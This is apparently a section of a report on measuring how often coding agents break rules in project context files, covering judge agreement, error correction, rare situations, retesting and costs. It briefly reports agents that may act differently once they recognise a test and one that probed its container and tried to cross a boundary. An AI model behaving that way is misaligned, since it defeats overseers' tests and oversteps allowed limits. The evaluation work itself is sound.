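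Different tasks from the same repository may also resemble each other. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out that the usual corrections make results look too precise when there are only a few groups, and that pilots are usually too small to estimate r well. A team with two repositories can learn how its agent behaves in those two, but should be cautious about generalizing to a third.

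### When another model judges compliance

A program can check whether an agent ran `npm install`, but it can't reliably decide whether the agent did "exactly what the task asks". Researchers often have another model make such judgements, so the results reflect the judge's mistakes as well as the agent's.

Several projects have compared judges with people. *iPrefBench* (2026) and *iOSWorld* (2026) test agents that operate phones, *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) tests groups of agents that work together, and *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tests for undesirable behaviour in a model's replies. The table includes Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement.

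| Source | What the judge assessed | Raw agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *iPrefBench* | Individual criteria in 100 runs | 95.7% | 0.89 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Whether a reply showed a given violation | 86.7% | 0.71 |
| *The Collaboration Tax* | Four aspects of teamwork | Not given | 0.51 to 0.73 |
| *iOSWorld* | Runs judged one step at a time | Not given | 0.51 to 0.61 |

People in the *EUDAIMONIA* study agreed with each other only slightly more often, in 88.9% of cases, so some of the disagreement comes from the questions. The step-by-step judge in *iOSWorld* did worse mainly because it was too lenient, and a lenient judge would miss breaches in a compliance test. None of the four studies tested whether coding agents followed a context file, so a team can't use their figures for its own judge.

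Raw agreement can be high even when the judge is nearly useless. *AgentLTL* (2026) compared a model judge with a program that checked whether an agent's answers had support in its log. They agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 runs. But the program accepted 20.9% of the answers and the judge 6.4%, and random verdicts at those rates would have agreed about 75% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.09.

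The choice of judge also affects the result. In *OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026), three models scored the same work by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude followed every instruction in 25.9%, 27.2% or 31.3% of tasks, depending on the judge.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a correction for a judge with known error rates. Applied to breaches, it is:

true breach rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (specificity + sensitivity − 1)

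Sensitivity is the share of real breaches that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of clean runs that it passes. Suppose the agent breaks a rule in 1% of runs, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%. The judge will flag about 3.9% of runs, and about three quarters of those flags will be false. An evaluator who knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity can use them to correct the 3.9% back to 1%.

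But the correction is only as accurate as the error rates it uses. If the team believed the specificity was 98%, it would calculate a breach rate of 2.1%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that a judge's error rates can differ between the models it assesses, which can produce a false difference when a team compares an old model with a new one.

When breaches are rare, having a person read every flagged run is simpler (about 12 out of 300 in this example). This removes the false alarms but doesn't catch breaches the judge missed. The team can estimate how many the judge misses by planting breaches in old logs, though planted breaches may be easier to spot than real ones.

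### What a clean result can miss

Researchers tend to test the rules that are easiest to check. Dang and colleagues extracted 1,759 rules from project documentation and kept 823 after removing recommendations, rules outside the agent's control and rules without an objective test. McMillan chose the marker comment because a program could find it without error, and cautions that its compliance rate may not apply to harder instructions. An average over testable rules is therefore weak evidence of how often agents follow a rule such as "keep changes easy to review".

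A test can also leave out the situation in which the rule fails. In the inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues, 100 sessions had no breaches before compaction. Applying the 3/n formula to those sessions would give a breach rate below 3%, but the rate after compaction was 30%. The estimate was correct for the conditions before compaction, but it couldn't account for compaction itself, which hadn't happened yet.

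A random sample of 300 sessions has a 74% chance of missing a situation that arises in 1 of every 1,000, so a team testing the pnpm rule should deliberately include rare situations, such as long sessions with compaction, a README that recommends npm, and a machine where pnpm is missing. It should report the results for each separately, because a good average over ordinary tasks could hide a high breach rate in one of these situations. It should also check that each run reached the point where the agent could break the rule. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's replays of a destructive git command never reached that point.

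Agents might also behave differently when they recognise a test, and Dhuri's experiment shows how easily they can do so. In three runs, OpenCode listed the programs running in its container. Two of the lists included the command that controlled the experiment, and one included the gate. OpenCode tried to cross a boundary in five runs, including two of these three, so the information didn't reliably make it cautious. Three runs are far too few to show whether the information had any effect.

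The best protection against a misleading result is to make the test resemble ordinary work, using real past tasks and no file or process names that reveal it is a test. The team can then apply the same check to logs from daily use. If the agent complies noticeably less often there, the test was unrepresentative, whether because the agent recognised it or because the tasks were too easy.

### Retesting after a change

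A result applies to one combination of model, harness and instruction file. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) recommends retesting an agent after any change to its prompt, tools, knowledge base or model.

Harnesses change often enough to make this difficult. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) found that five open-source harnesses averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. They also ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code on 50 programming tasks without changing the model. The share of tasks solved didn't improve significantly, though later releases used nearly twice as many tokens. The project's automated checks caught none of the specific declines in quality they documented.

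The study measured task success and cost, not whether agents followed rules. But changes to context management, the part of the harness that assembles the model's input, were among those most often associated with worse results, and such changes could easily affect how a rule reaches the model.

Running 300 tests for every release could require 5,400 runs a week for a single rule. It is more practical to stay on one version of the harness and repeat all 300 tests before a planned upgrade.

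The model can change even when the team hasn't upgraded anything. Dhuri found several ways to lose track of it:

- Codex ran its default model instead of the one named in the plan, because the command didn't specify a model.
- Gemini CLI recorded two different models within a single step in 62 steps, although the command named only one.
- OpenCode used a general name for a DeepSeek model, and its records didn't show which version answered.

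A team should therefore read the model's name from the logs, and can also run a small regular test. Suppose it runs 30 varied tasks each week and investigates if the agent breaks the rule in two or more. If compliance has fallen from 99% to 90%, each weekly test has about an 82% chance of raising the alarm. If compliance is still 99%, the chance of a false alarm is about 4%. A smaller decline could go unnoticed for weeks.

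### What breach rate is low enough?

The acceptable breach rate depends on what a breach costs and what it would cost to prevent. Suppose a rule applies 1,000 times a year, and a hook that enforces it costs $500 a year, including upkeep and time lost to false alarms. If the hook stops every breach, it pays for itself once the expected loss without it exceeds $500:

breach rate × 1,000 × cost of one breach > $500

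The table applies this to two rules. The costs are invented, except for the price per run, which comes from Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's replays.

| | Use pnpm, never npm | Never delete customer records |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one breach | $20 | $20,000 |
| Expected yearly loss at a 1% breach rate | $200 | $200,000 |
| Breach rate above which the hook pays for itself | 2.5% | 0.0025% |
| Clean runs needed to show a lower rate | 120 | 120,000 |
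| Cost of those runs at 12 cents each | About $14 | About $14,400 |

For the pnpm rule, the team can spend $14 on a test to find out whether it needs a $500 hook. Proving that the written rule on customer records is reliable enough would cost about 29 times as much as the hook, so testing the text first makes no financial sense. Even if 300 runs produced no breaches, the true breach rate could still be 400 times the acceptable rate.

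Real hooks miss some breaches, which raises the break-even rate a little. If this hook stopped 90% of them, the rate for the pnpm rule would be 2.8%. A larger problem is that the calculation treats one loss of $20,000 as equal to a thousand losses of $20. A small company that could survive the thousand small losses but not the large one should accept a lower breach rate than the formula suggests.

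### Existing tests and what they leave out

A team doesn't have to design everything itself, because some public benchmarks already include rules, tasks and scoring methods. Examples are the benchmarks from Dang and colleagues and from Ding and colleagues, and RepoComplianceBench, which Yang and colleagues built for their study of AI contribution rules.

| Collection | Contents | Scoring | What it leaves out |
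|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-CC, by Dang and colleagues | 823 rules from 12 projects, 500 tasks | Programs that read logs and changed files | Recommendations and rules without an objective test |
| OctoBench, by Ding and colleagues | 217 tasks with 7,098 checks, in three harnesses | Three model judges | Rules whose breach isn't a clear yes or no |
| RepoComplianceBench, by Yang and colleagues | Drawn from 455 AI contribution rules in 102 communities | Programs and a model | All other project rules |

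OctoBench comes closest to testing context files as agents receive them, because its tasks combine repository files with system prompts, skills and user requests. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the eight models tested, passed 85.6% of the checks on average but passed every check in only 28.1% of tasks.

These collections can help a team choose a model or a harness, but they can't show whether an agent follows the team's own rules, because each contains a fixed set of other people's rules. Dang and colleagues found that only 1.5% of the rules in their collection had a close match in another of the 12 projects, and that some rules contradicted each other. For example, Django requires an issue number in commit messages, while Flask prohibits one.

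None of the three starts automatically whenever a team edits its context file. *AgentAssay* (2026) describes a general tool for repeated tests of this kind that connects to ten agent frameworks. The tool reports a pass, a failure or an inconclusive result. It stops a test once the evidence is strong enough, which its developers say cuts the number of runs by 78%. A team would still have to define what counts as a breach of each rule. The reduction would also probably be much smaller for rare breaches, because a clean run is almost equally likely whether the agent breaks the rule once in 100 runs or once in 1,000.
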